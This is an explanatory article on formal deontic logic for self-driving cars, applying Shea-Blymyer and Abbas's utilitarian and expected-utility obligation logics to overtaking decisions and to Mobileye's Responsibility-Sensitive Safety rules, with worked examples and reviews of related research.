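This function makes the ego extremely cautious about passing. In the earlier example, the ego and an oncoming car both drive at 20 m/s, so they approach each other at 40 m/s, and the ego spends 10 s in the oncoming lane. Suppose the function counts only the time to collision with the oncoming car, capped at 60 s so that every value is finite. If the cars are 500 m apart when the ego pulls out, they are 100 m apart when it returns, and the shortest time to collision is 2.5 s. If they start 2 km apart, it is 40 s. An ego that stays behind is never on a collision course with the oncoming car, so it gets the full 60 s. Staying therefore dominates in both cases, and the ego has a duty not to pass even with 2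 km of clear road. The designer entered no value for any individual history, but in choosing this function, they decided that waiting does not make a history worse.

To find out whether a car has a given duty, the algorithm first calculates the best and worst value that each action can lead to. It discards any action whose best value is below the worst value of another action. An ordinary model checker then tests whether every possible course of events after each remaining action satisfies the formula. If they all do, the car has the duty. The 2021 paper includes an implementation in Python.

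Comparing the ranges is exact only if the other agents have no choices in the model. In the example of the two following distances, the values run from 5 to 8 for the 20 m gap and from 0 to 7 for the 5 m gap. These ranges overlap, so the algorithm would keep both actions and fail to find the duty to keep the longer gap, even though that duty follows from the definition of dominance. An engineer who models other drivers' choices would have to compare the ranges separately for each combination of those choices.

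### A duty about energy use

By definition, whatever all optimal actions guarantee is obligatory, even if it has nothing to do with the values. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point this out with an example in which every history of staying also satisfies an arbitrary formula χ, such as a limit on the motor's energy consumption. The ego then ought to see to it that it does not pass and that χ holds. They accept this result because χ is a necessary condition for achieving an optimal history.

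Suppose the motor always uses less than 20 kW when the ego stays behind and more than 20 kW when the ego passes. The ego then has a duty at m to keep the motor below 20 kW, even if the designer considered only the risk of collision. This is harmless within DAU, since any ego that stays behind fulfils the duty automatically. The duty could even provide a warning, because a motor using 30 kW would show that the ego was not doing what it ought to do. The duty no longer holds at m′, where changing back may require hard acceleration.

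The duty causes problems when it is taken out of its context. If an engineer copied "keep the motor below 20 kW" into a list of rules, that rule would prevent the ego from accelerating out of danger once it has pulled out. Counting violations also stops making sense, because an ego that passes violates the duty not to pass, the duty about the motor and every other duty that staying would have fulfilled.

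Such duties remain under the stricter operator dstit, which excludes facts the ego cannot affect, such as rain that falls in every history through m. But the motor's consumption depends on what the ego does, so the ego ought to see to it deliberatively that the motor stays below 20 kW.

Some irrelevant duties arise only because the tree leaves out possible futures. If the designer adds a history in which the slower car speeds up on a hill and the ego needs 25 kW to follow it, staying behind no longer guarantees less than 20 kW, and the duty to use less than 20 kW disappears. Other irrelevant duties would remain in any realistic tree, such as a duty to keep the ego's tyres off the paint on the far edge of the road, which staying behind always guarantees. DAU stores the value of each history but not the reasons for it, so it cannot distinguish a duty that the designer cared about from a side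 effect.

Each duty also implies weaker duties. If the ego ought to stay in its lane, it also ought to see to it that it either stays in its lane or hits the oncoming car, because any action that guarantees the first part guarantees the whole. This is Ross's paradox, which also affects standard deontic logic. A derived duty of the form "A or B" therefore does not mean that the ego may choose between A and B.

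### "If it passes, it ought to return"

DAU also has conditional obligations, written ⊙([ego cstit: A] / B), meaning that under condition B the ego ought to see to it that A. The 2021 definition by Shea-Blymyer and Abbas works in three steps:

1. Keep every action that contains at least one history on which B is true.
2. Compare these actions using only the histories on which B is true, and keep those that no other action strictly dominates.
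3. The conditional obligation holds if A is true on every history in each remaining action.

An action needs only one history on which B is true to pass step 1, because the ego often cannot guarantee B by its present action alone, though later actions may still bring it about. But step 3 again covers all of the action's histories, including any on which B is false.

A conditional obligation is different from an implication whose consequent is an ought, B → ⊙[ego cstit: A]. The puzzle about accelerating in the previous section is a good test of this difference. Its three ranked options can take the values 9 (staying behind at a steady speed), 8 (pulling out and accelerating) and 7 (pulling out without accelerating).

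Given that the ego pulls out, only the actions worth 8 and 7 remain. The better one guarantees acceleration, so the conditional obligation to accelerate holds. But the implication "if the ego pulls out, then it ought to accelerate" is false on the histories in which the ego pulls out, because its "ought" still refers to all three actions, and the optimal one, staying behind, does not involve accelerating.

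"If it passes, it ought to return" does not hold as a conditional obligation at m, although the ego will have a duty to return at m′. Take the six histories h₁ to h₆ again. Let B be "the ego changes lanes now" and A be "the ego is in its own lane four steps from now", which allows enough time for the latest return. Step 1 leaves only the action "pull out", which has no competitor in step 2. Step 3 fails because this action contains h₆, on which the ego never returns.

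The constraint on undivided histories prevents the ego from choosing "pull out and return" as a single action at m, because the futures in which it returns and the one in which it remains out do not separate until m′. At m, the ego can only choose to pull out, which does not guarantee a return.

By contrast, the implication B → ⊙[ego cstit: A] is true on every history through m, because the optimal action is to stay behind, and an ego that stays behind is still in its own lane four steps later. The formula is true only because of what happens when the ego does not pass, even though it looks like a duty to return after passing. If A is instead "the ego later changes back", the implication is false on h₃ to h₆, since an ego that stays behind never changes back.

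Making the condition stricter does not make the conditional obligation hold. Suppose B is "the ego changes lanes now and never collides", which excludes h₆. Step 2 then compares only h₃, h₄ and h₅, but step 3 uses the whole action, which still includes h₆. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found the same effect when they checked a controller for joining and leaving a motorway. They tested the obligation never to collide, under the condition that the car never collides. It failed in every state except the one in which the car had given up joining, even though it sounds almost like a tautology. In the other states, no action by the car alone could guarantee that there would be no collision, because another driver could always cause one.

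The intended duty needs a "next" operator in front of the ought:

change → X ⊙[ego cstit: ◇[0:2] change].

If the ego changes lanes now, then at the next moment it ought to see to it that it changes lanes within two steps. This conditional is true at m on every history, because on h₁ and h₂ the ego does not change lanes now, and on the other four the next moment is m′, where the duty holds. The grammar of the 2021 paper allows such formulas. A duty at m to plan the whole manoeuvre, out and back, would need a logic that evaluates sequences of choices. According to Bartha's review, Horty's book covers this in its treatment of strategic oughts.

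## What ought the car to do when passing is risky but worthwhile?

In the passing example, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas rank every future of waiting above every future of passing. Even an hour behind a tractor ranks above a perfectly smooth pass, so the car ought to wait however straight and empty the road is. The designer's ranking therefore settles the question before anyone applies the logic. Most drivers would prefer a smooth pass to waiting, and would hesitate only because pulling out might end in a crash.

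Suppose, then, that waiting is worth 5, a successful pass 10 and a collision −1000. The ego vehicle cannot control whether an oncoming car appears, so that goes in the columns:

| | Road stays clear | Oncoming car appears |
|---|---|---|
| Ego waits | 5 | 5 |
| Ego passes | 10 | −1000 |

Passing is better in the left column and waiting is better in the right, so neither action dominates. Both are therefore optimal, and under DAU the ego has no duty to pass and no duty to wait. DAU still rules out dominated actions, such as waiting 2 m behind the slower car if that is worth only 4 in both columns.

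Dominance depends only on the order of the values in each column and ignores probabilities, so the result would be the same if a collision were worth 4 instead of −1000, or if an oncoming car appeared in every second pass instead of one in a million. Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, discusses this limit using two gambles, one of which has both a larger gain if you win and a larger loss if you lose. Rules that ignore probability tend to permit both gambles, even when one has the higher expected value. A pass on a two-lane road is nearly always a gamble of this kind.

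Horty deliberately avoided expected values. In a passage that Nair quotes, he objects that the probabilities are often unavailable or meaningless, especially when the outcome depends on the choice of another free agent, such as an oncoming driver.

### Expected Act Utilitarianism

In 2022, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas introduced Expected Act Utilitarianism (EAU), which keeps DAU's tree of moments, histories and actions but compares actions by expected value. Each step in the tree has a probability, Pr(m′|m), that the ego's action at moment m leads to moment m′. The quality of an action K is

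Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′|m) × max Q(K′).

The sum is over every moment m′ that can follow K, and the maximum is over the actions K′ open to the ego at m′. Once the ego has no more choices that matter, Q(K) is the probability-weighted average value of the histories in K. An action is optimal if no other action has a higher quality. The definition of "ought" is otherwise the same as in DAU.

EAU uses probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) to describe what happens. In PCTL, P≥0.999[□¬collision] means "with a probability of at least 99.9%, the ego never collides". Such formulas are necessary because a risky action guarantees little. If passing is optimal and has a 0.1% risk of collision, the ego has a duty to keep the probability of avoiding a collision at 99.9% or more, but no duty to make a collision impossible, since passing doesn't do that. In the same example, DAU yields no duty about collisions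 at all.

EAU also connects duties to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for entering each state. The probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there.

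Shea-Blymyer and Abbas turn an MDP into a tree by treating each visit to a state as a moment. The value of a history is the discounted sum of its rewards. They show that EAU's optimal actions are then exactly those that satisfy the Bellman equation, the standard condition for optimal decisions in an MDP. An engineer can therefore use existing algorithms to compute a car's duties from its rewards. The results may be unwelcome, as in Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's example of a car that is permitted to endanger others to reduce the risk to its own passengers. A designer could create such a permission through the rewards without noticing.

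### How safe a pass has to be

Let p be the probability that a pass ends in a collision. The expected value of passing is

10(1 − p) − 1000p = 10 − 1010p.

This exceeds 5 if p is below 5/1010, about 0.495% or one in 202. The ego ought to pass if p is below that threshold and wait if it is above. In general, the threshold is (s − w)/(s − c), where s is the value of a successful pass, w of waiting and c of a collision.

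If a collision is worth −100,000, the expected value of passing is 10 − 100,010p, and the threshold falls to about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. For a pass with a risk of 0.1%, the two numbers give opposite duties:

| Value of a collision | Threshold for p | Expected value of passing at p = 0.1% | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 0.495% | 8.99 | Pass |
| −100,000 | 0.005% | −90.01 | Wait |

A designer can interpret such a number by converting it into time. At the threshold of 0.495%, there are 201 successful passes for every collision. Suppose the gain of 5 per pass stands for the 167 s that the ego saves over 10 km by passing a car travelling at 15 m/s. A penalty of −1000 then makes a head-on collision equivalent to the roughly 9 hours of driving time that those 201 passes save, and −100,000 makes it equivalent to about 39 days. Both penalties seem far too low for a crash that could kill several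 people, although −1000 looks severe beside 5 and 10.

The threshold also depends on how much time the ego saves by passing. Passing a car at 18 m/s saves 56 s over the same distance, a third as much, so a successful pass would be worth about 6.7. With a collision valued at −1000, the threshold falls to about 0.17%. That pass also needs 1,000 m of clear road instead of 400 m, so the ego has to meet a stricter limit on a more difficult pass. None of the if-then rules in the earlier sections accounts for the time saved in this way.

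A rough traffic model relates p to how much road the ego can see. Suppose oncoming cars drive at 20 m/s and arrive independently of each other, on average one every 400 m. The pass needs 400 m of clear road, but a bend hides the last 100 m. The probability that a car is in the hidden part is 1 − e^(−100/400), or about 22%. If every car in the hidden part led to a collision, the ego could pass only if the bend hid less than 2 m of the road it needed. If a collision were valued at −100,000, the limit would be 2 cm. In practice, the ego must see the whole stretch under either limit.

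The choice between them matters more if other drivers can be relied on to brake. Suppose they prevent 99 out of 100 collisions. If a collision is valued at −100,000, the bend may hide up to 2 m, but at −1000 it may hide up to about 270 m. At 270 m, the ego would have a duty to pass even though almost half of its passes would force an oncoming driver to brake. This happens because none of the three values is for a near miss, which therefore counts as a successful pass worth the full 10. A designer who anticipates near misses could add a fourth value for them.

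Someone also has to estimate p. If a car completes n passes without a collision, a statistical rule of thumb gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n, with 95% confidence. It takes about 600 such passes to show that p is below 0.495%, and about 60,000 to show that it is below 0.005%. The resulting figure is an average over many roads, but the ego's decision depends on the risk of this pass on this bend. Horty's objection therefore has some force, though a cautious designer can use an upper limit for p instead of a best estimate.

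EAU permits both passing and waiting only when their expected values are exactly equal. At a risk of 0.49% the ego ought to pass, and at 0.50% it ought to wait, although nobody could measure that difference on the road. Traffic law usually permits overtaking without ever requiring it, as with the slow cyclist on the road with the solid line. A designer who wants to keep that freedom could treat passing as permitted rather than required whenever it has the higher expected value.

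### Does a later mistake count against pulling out now?

The danger can also come entirely from what the ego does later, because an action in DAU includes every future it leaves open. Suppose the road is certain to stay clear long enough for the ego to pass. At moment m the ego can wait, which is worth 5, or pull out. If it pulls out, at moment m′ it can return to its lane, for a total value of 10, or stay in the opposite lane until it crashes, for −1000.

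Pulling out and returning is best, and the ego can do both. But the histories of pulling out have values from −1000 to 10, so neither pulling out nor waiting dominates the other. DAU again yields no duty to do either. It does not even yield a duty to avoid the combination of pulling out and remaining out, because pulling out is optimal and does not guarantee that the ego will return.

Moral philosophers discuss the same structure using Michael Zimmerman's example of someone invited to a former girlfriend's wedding. Going and behaving well would be best, going and behaving badly would be worst, and declining would be in between. The guest could behave well but would not. Possibilists hold that the guest ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best available course. Actualists deny this, because accepting would lead to the worst result.

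Nair gives these outcomes the values 10, −5 and 2 and applies Horty's basic "ought". The result is that the guest has no duty to accept or to decline, which agrees with neither camp's view. The logic treats the guest's later choice as an event outside the guest's control. Nair also finds it strange that the guest has no duty to avoid accepting and then misbehaving.

EAU compares the actions in the possibilist way. Its formula for Q(K) takes the maximum over the ego's later actions, so pulling out is worth 10 and the ego ought to pull out. EAU assigns no probabilities to the ego's own choices, and Nair quotes Sven Ove Hansson, another deontic logician, in support of this. Hansson argues that someone deciding whether to keep some extra income or give it to charity should not be influenced by how likely they are to do either, because then they would not be treating both options as open.

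The argument is less convincing for a car, whose later "choice" may be a software fault. Suppose that in 1% of passes the software freezes at m′, and the ego remains out and crashes. Suppose also that a return has a 0.1% risk of collision, so that it is worth 8.99. If the designer models remaining out as an action that the ego could avoid, pulling out is worth 8.99 and the ego ought to pass. If the designer models it as chance, pulling out is worth

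0.99 × 8.99 − 0.01 × 1000 = −1.10,

and the ego ought to wait. With these values, waiting becomes the duty once the software freezes in more than about 0.4% of passes.

Nair describes a compromise that Holly Smith proposed and Douglas Portmore and Jacob Ross developed further. On this view, what an agent ought to do depends on what the agent can control now. If resolving now to behave well would lead the guest to do so, the guest cannot use the prospect of misbehaving as an excuse to decline. If the resolution would make no difference, the guest ought to decline.

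For a car, the answer depends on the planner. If the plan that the ego adopts at m reliably determines what it does at m′, the futures in which it fails to return should not count against pulling out. If a fault or later replanning can override the plan, those futures should count, weighted by how often engineers observe such failures in tests. The manufacturer ought to repair the software, as a possibilist might point out, but until it does, the car should stay behind the tractor.

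### Duties that cover a whole policy

The 2022 form of EAU leaves a gap because it implies that the ego ought to pull out but has no duty at m to return. It selects pulling out because the ego can then return, but its test of what pulling out guarantees again includes the history in which the ego stays out.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, closed this gap with strategic obligations, following Horty's idea of a strategic ought. A policy specifies what the ego does at every moment it might reach. An optimal policy uses only optimal actions. The ego strategically ought to ensure A if and only if A is true on every history that can occur under each optimal policy:

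⊗[ego s-stit: A] holds at m if and only if H_{m,π} ⊆ |A| for every optimal policy π.

H_{m,π} is the set of histories that remain possible from m if the ego follows π. In the example, the only optimal policy is to pull out at m and return at m′. The history in which the ego remains out is not in this policy's set, so at m the ego already has a duty to pull out and return. Evaluating single actions, as in the previous section, does not yield this duty.

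According to Nair, Horty's strategic ought also gives the possibilist verdict on the wedding. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's version likewise assumes that the agent always follows its best policy. A designer who uses it must therefore represent software faults as probabilities, or the duties will be those of a car that never makes mistakes.

To check a strategic obligation, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's program first computes an optimal policy and deletes every action that the policy does not use. This leaves a Markov chain, a model with chance but no choices. The model checker Storm then tests whether the chain satisfies the PCTL formula. If there are several optimal policies, the program selects only one, so at the threshold where waiting and passing have equal value, it could report a duty to pass that does not follow from the definition. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that they could change the program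 to check all optimal policies.

### What the experiments tested

In a 2022 experiment, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried to find which duties a set of rewards implies. Listing them all is impractical because even short formulas can number more than 100,000, and most are trivial, such as a randomly generated duty about a square the agent could never enter. They therefore built a tool that proposes formulas, has a person score how interesting they are, and uses the scores to choose the next ones. A model checker ensures that the agent has each proposed duty.

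Four graduate students in computer science tried the tool on "cliff-world", a small grid with a start, a goal, two walls and a cliff. Each move succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise slips in one of the other three directions. After 30 scored formulas, each student rated ten new formulas from the tool and ten random ones. The tool's formulas averaged 66 out of 100 and the random ones 13. With four participants this is a pilot, and a formula rated interesting is not necessarily important. For example, one of the successful formulas was a duty to keep a reasonable chance of reaching the goal, which the agent would have met whatever it did first.

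In the 2024 paper, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested the method on a larger model, an MDP for balancing a pole on a moving cart, with 50,000 states and more than three million transitions. For the formulas whose times they report, checking a strategic obligation took 21 to 25 seconds on an ordinary laptop processor. That is fast enough for checking a design, but too slow for a car that has to decide within a few seconds whether to pull out.

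They also checked a contrary-to-duty obligation in a grid where a drone flies in strong wind. The drone ought to move to a checkpoint with a probability of at least 0.7. If the wind pushes it north instead, it ought to return to the start with a probability of at least 0.6, so that it can try again. They verified this second obligation by forcing the drone north and checking its duties from there. An engineer could similarly test a car's duty to return by placing the car in the opposite lane of the model.

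### Changing a policy to meet an obligation

When the policy that earns the most reward does not satisfy an obligation, the 2024 method changes the policy and leaves the rewards alone. A designer could change the rewards instead, but the resulting policy might still not satisfy the obligation. In the method's main example, a drone must take medical material to a hospital. It gains 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 everywhere else, so its best policy is the shortest route, which crosses a playground. The designers add an obligation to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75.

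The method starts from a policy that gives each action in each state a probability. It then computes how a small change in these probabilities would affect the expected reward, and how it would affect the probability of avoiding the playground. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas compared three ways of using this information:

- **Line search** mixes the policy with the highest reward and the safest policy in different proportions. The best mixture that met the obligation was simply the safest policy.
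- **Average gradient** improves both quantities at once. The drone avoided the playground almost always, but its expected reward fell from a maximum of 142 to just under 110.
- **Alternating gradient** improves safety while the probability is below 0.75 and reward while it is above. The expected reward was almost 120, and the probability of avoiding the playground oscillated around 0.75.

For passing, this approach would let the designer leave the collision out of the value function and instead require, for instance, P≥0.9999[□¬collision]. The designer still has to choose a number, and the paper recommends basing it on a risk analysis that reflects what stakeholders will accept. But a limit of one collision in 10,000 is easier to discuss than a value of −100,000, and the limit stays the same however much time the ego would save.

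The alternating method uses nearly all the risk the obligation allows, because it can trade any spare safety for reward. A policy that oscillates around the limit will also sometimes violate it, so an engineer would have to set the limit with a margin and check the final policy.

Another problem is that a policy can satisfy the obligation by choosing at random, without making any pass safer. Suppose a pass has a collision risk of 0.2% and the obligation allows 0.1%. A car that always passes violates the obligation, but one that passes at random half the time satisfies it. To prevent this, the obligation would have to apply again when the ego pulls out.

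Another experiment shows a drawback of a policy without memory. The designers allowed the drone to cross the playground if it also visited a checkpoint where someone inspects its cargo. This should have been a good route, but its expected reward was below 40. The drone's policy depends only on its present position, so it could not switch to the faster route after the inspection. A model of passing must likewise include in the current state any past event that affects a duty, such as an illegal crossing of the line.

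Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also tested agents that had to discover the rewards by exploring, in 24 randomly generated grids. Coins brought reward, but each agent ought to have a probability above 0.75 of avoiding them. During training, a "shield" blocked every action that would violate this obligation. With the alternating method, the probability of avoiding coins without the shield rose towards 0.75 but levelled off slightly below it. Agents that learned only from reward relied on the shield, and without it their probability fell below 0.2 on average. Similarly, a car might never learn to avoid dangerous passes if a supervisor vetoes them during training.

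### Work from 2025 and 2026

The direct successor is *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025). Their algorithm also maximises the agent's mission reward under an EAU constraint, and they prove that it reaches a local maximum, meaning that no small change would improve the policy, though a very different policy might be better. In the passing case, it could in principle settle on always waiting even when a well-timed pass would also meet the constraint. The algorithm considers only policies without random choices, which excludes the car that passes half of the time.

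Makarova and Abbas separate the mission from the norm because some goals cannot be expressed as a single reward. Their example is a care robot that could save time by changing the order of a person's shower, breakfast and medication, but doing so would ignore what people expect of a normal morning. For a car, saving time would be the mission and keeping the risk low would be the norm.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) combines duties and reinforcement learning without EAU. Fulfilling a duty to reach a goal requires a whole sequence of actions, and the learned policy determines the one right action in each state. A duty to respect a constraint allows any sequence that keeps a violation sufficiently unlikely. Returning to the lane would be a duty to reach a goal, and avoiding a collision would be a duty to respect a constraint.

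The doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a learning agent supervised by a component that weighs arguments for and against applying a norm. Its subject matter is closer to traffic. The examples include prohibitions on speeding and on stopping on the road, and the test environments are called Taxi.

Nobody seems to have published a test of EAU on driving. The 2022 and 2024 experiments used grids and a pole-balancing task, and Makarova and Abbas illustrate their algorithm on sample MDPs. A realistic test would need a model of a two-lane road with oncoming traffic, limited visibility and measured failure rates, and its designers would have to assign a collision a value they were willing to defend.

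## What happens when Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is put into deontic logic?

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas have applied EAU's predecessor, DAU, to a set of driving rules from the car industry. They chose Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a proposal from Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, based RSS on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They sum it up in five rules:

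1. Keep from running into the car in front.
2. Never make a reckless cut-in.
3. Wait for others to give you the right of way instead of taking it.
4. Take extra care where you cannot see far.
5. Prevent an accident whenever you can do so without causing a different one.

RSS is meant to produce a car that never causes an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in an accident, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if the cars beside it drive into it.

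### Safe distances and the proper response

Behind the rules are formulas for safe distances. For two cars going the same way, the rear car R needs a gap of

d = v_R·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_R + a·ρ)²/(2b_min) − v_F²/(2b_max)

to the front car F. Here ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it may accelerate during that time, b_min is the least it must brake afterwards, and b_max is the hardest the front car may brake. A negative result counts as zero. The safe distance in the German motorway work had the same structure but assumed that the rear car keeps a constant speed while its driver reacts.

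Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s towards a car travelling at 15 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². During the response time the ego covers 21 m and reaches 22 m/s, and then needs 60.5 m to stop. The front car stops in about 14 m, so the safe distance is about 67 m. If the ego responds in 0.3 s and brakes at 7 m/s², the safe distance is only 22 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these parameters because the values determine what drivers may assume about each other. If b_max were infinite, every car would have to treat the one in front as stationary, and normal traffic would be impossible.

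For cars driving towards each other, the safe distance is the sum of both stopping distances, including the distance travelled during the response time. The car on the wrong side of the road has to brake harder. If both cars drive at 20 m/s, and the ego vehicle in the oncoming lane brakes at 4 m/s² while the oncoming car brakes at 3 m/s², the safe distance is about 183 m.

RSS also defines safe distances sideways. A situation is dangerous only if two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the required reaction, called the proper response, depends on which of these distances became unsafe last:

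- If the cars were already side by side and one moves over, both must stop moving sideways towards each other.
- If one car is catching up with another, the rear car must brake after its response time, and the front car must not brake harder than b_max.
- If the cars are approaching head-on, both must brake to a standstill.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collision can occur if every car responds properly. Every collision begins with a dangerous situation, and the proper responses end each dangerous situation before the cars touch. If another driver fails to respond, the ego vehicle must also try to avoid a collision, as long as this doesn't break its duties towards anyone else.

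These distances make passing much harder than in the first section's example, which needed 400 m of clear road. With the first set of parameters, the ego has to be in the other lane before it is within 67 m of the slower car, and can't return until it is 27 m ahead. Including two car lengths, it has to gain about 105 m on the slower car, which takes 21 s and 836 m of clear road. It needs another 183 m to avoid a dangerous situation with the oncoming car at the end of the pass, for a total of about 1,020 m.

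But RSS doesn't require the ego to have that much road when it pulls out. If an oncoming car is 300 m away, the distance is still safe, and the situation becomes dangerous only about 3 s later. Both cars then have to stop, facing each other in the same lane. Neither car has crashed or broken a distance rule, but the ego should not have started the pass. The distance formulas compare stopping distances and contain no term for how long the manoeuvre takes.

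### RSS in 2026

Mobileye's *AV Safety* page still lists RSS among the company's technologies. A May 2026 headline there announces that TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had certified Mobileye's safety approach for Level 4, meaning driving without human supervision under defined conditions. The headline doesn't mention RSS.

Tom's Hardware reported in *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS* that a working group of the engineering association IEEE would also use RSS as the starting point for a standard. The group's first project, IEEE 2846, defines the assumptions about other road users that a safety model has to consider, according to an Intel report on the document-sharing site Relayto.

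Researchers now often use RSS as one component of a larger system. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates critical test scenarios, describes RSS as widely adopted but its distances as intentionally conservative. It therefore calculates shorter distances from physical limits to find situations that a car could survive but its software might not handle. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) treats RSS as one way to set thresholds for a car's safety margins. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) extends RSS to cars that run some of their driving functions outside the vehicle.

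*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof that cars following RSS do not collide lengthwise. It models the cars' choices and continuous motion in the theorem prover KeYmaera X. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas instead treat the rules as obligations and study what follows from them.

### The lane-change rules in DAU

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas skip rules 4 and 5 because they consider them too vague to formalise. That judgement seems harsh, since the original RSS paper defines both mathematically. Where visibility is limited, the ego has to assume that a car may be in any hidden position, driving at any speed up to a reasonable limit. An ego that wants to pass before a bend needs to consider this possibility.

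Their treatment of rule 1 introduces an operator pattern that matters later. If φ means "the ego hits the car ahead", the obvious version of the rule is ⊙[ego cstit: ¬φ], which requires the ego to guarantee that there is no such collision. They also give a weaker version:

⊙[ego cstit: ¬[ego dstit: φ]].

This requires the ego to *refrain* from hitting the car ahead, that is, it must not choose an action that makes the collision certain when it could have avoided doing so. This weaker duty still applies on a long or unpredictable drive, where no single action can rule out every collision. But an ego following 2 m behind at 20 m/s also fulfils it, as long as the car ahead might not brake.

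**The reckless cut-in.** With c for a careful cut-in and r for a reckless one, rule 2 becomes

⊙[ego cstit: □((c ∨ r) → ¬r)].

The ego ought to ensure that whenever a cut-in happens, it is not reckless. The condition "whenever a cut-in happens" adds nothing, because the part inside the brackets is false exactly when r, a reckless cut-in, is true. The formula therefore reduces to ⊙[ego cstit: □¬r], "never cut in recklessly", and leaves "reckless" undefined. An engineer could use the RSS distances to define a reckless cut-in as one that creates a dangerous situation. With the parameters above, returning 20 m in front of the slower car would be reckless, because the safe distance there is 27 m.

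**Right of way.** Let p mean that the ego proceeds through a stretch of road that others also want to use, and G that all the others have given way to it. Taking the right of way means proceeding without G, so the first formulation of rule 3 is

⊙[ego cstit: ¬(p ∧ ¬G)],

which is equivalent to ⊙[ego cstit: ¬p ∨ G]. The ego ought to ensure that either it doesn't proceed or everyone has given way.

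Suppose the ego is sliding into the oncoming lane on ice. It will proceed whatever action it takes, so ¬p is false on every history. An action can then guarantee "¬p or G" only by guaranteeing G. The ego therefore ought to make everyone else give way, a conclusion that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas reject as unreasonable.

They replace the rule with a version that they describe as more passive, where g means that the ego has been granted the right of way:

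⊙[ego cstit: □(¬g → ¬p)].

The new rule, "if the others do not give way, the ego does not proceed" (¬g → ¬p), is logically equivalent to ¬p ∨ g, so the same argument applies even though the wording sounds better in English. For a sliding ego, the new rule implies a duty to see to it that it is granted the right of way.

How serious this is depends on where the rule comes from. If an engineer derives duties from a tree of futures, the sliding ego usually can't make anyone yield, so none of its actions guarantees "¬p or G" and the duty lapses. The strange duty appears if the engineer insists that the rule hold at every moment. The refraining pattern offers a way out:

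⊙[ego cstit: g ∨ ¬[ego dstit: p]].

At the present moment, the ego must either have the right of way or not deliberately proceed. An ego that can't help sliding isn't proceeding deliberately, so it complies without any duty to influence others. As with rule 1, the drawback is that an action that will probably, but not certainly, take the ego into the other lane also complies.

Forbidding road users to take the right of way is not enough, because traffic would stop if nobody ever gave it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add a duty for the group of all road users to give the right of way to one of its members, without specifying which one.

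**Not waiting for a perfect gap.** Shea-Blymyer and Abbas take this sixth rule, which is not on Mobileye's list, from a passage in which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject an overcautious reading of the duty of care. On that reading, a car may change lanes only if the gap is large enough for everyone else to carry on undisturbed.

Let W mean that the ego does not proceed until it has been given the right of way, and w that it wants to change lanes. In 2020, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote the rule as an obligation:

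⊙([ego cstit: ¬[ego dstit: W]] / w).

Under the formula, if the ego vehicle wants to change lanes, it ought to refrain from ensuring that it waits. The accompanying comments say that the ego could still wait if it wished, and that RSS sometimes requires a car to force its way in. The formula supports the second comment better. An ego that commits to staying behind a tractor until the oncoming drivers give way would violate its duty, even though it endangers nobody.

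In 2021 they replaced the obligation with a permission:

P([ego cstit: ¬[ego dstit: W]] / w).

The wording of the rule also changed, from "you should not wait" for a perfect gap to "you do not have [to] wait" for one. This fits the original passage better, because RSS doesn't require the ego vehicle to wait or to push in. A cautious ego can now wait without breaking the rule.

The permission still conflicts with the right-of-way rule. An ego that guarantees never to proceed without the right of way also guarantees to wait for it, unless it sets off in the same step that it gets the right of way. If pushing in is possible, the ego then has a duty to wait deliberately, and in DAU it cannot also have permission not to. RSS avoids this conflict because a lane change requires only a gap in which the other driver can respond safely, and the other driver doesn't have to give way first. The DAU version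 treats waiting for a perfect gap the same as waiting for the right of way.

### Does RSS let a car facilitate accidents between others?

The most critical claim in both papers concerns what Mobileye calls star-shaped calculation. A car works out its proper response to each other car separately, then obeys the strictest of the resulting limits. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas take this to mean that accidents between two other cars are not the car's concern. They object that a driver can be at fault for such accidents. For example, a driver who brakes repeatedly may make the car behind brake too, and a third car may run into that one.

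Let φ now mean "two other cars collide". The argument goes as follows:

1. [ego dstit: φ] means that the ego deliberately sees to it that they collide. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call this facilitating the accident.
2. [ego dstit: ¬[ego dstit: φ]] means that the ego refrains from facilitating it.
3. [ego dstit: ¬[ego dstit: ¬[ego dstit: φ]]] means that the ego refrains from refraining.
4. RSS allows the ego to refrain from refraining.
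5. By a theorem in Horty's book, refraining from refraining is equivalent to doing, so formula 3 is equivalent to formula 1.
6. RSS therefore allows the ego to facilitate the accident.

The theorem is correct and easy to verify. Suppose some of the ego's actions guarantee the collision and others do not. Refraining means choosing one of the others, so refraining from refraining means choosing an action that guarantees the collision. If none of the ego's actions guarantees the collision, or if the collision is inevitable, both formulas are false.

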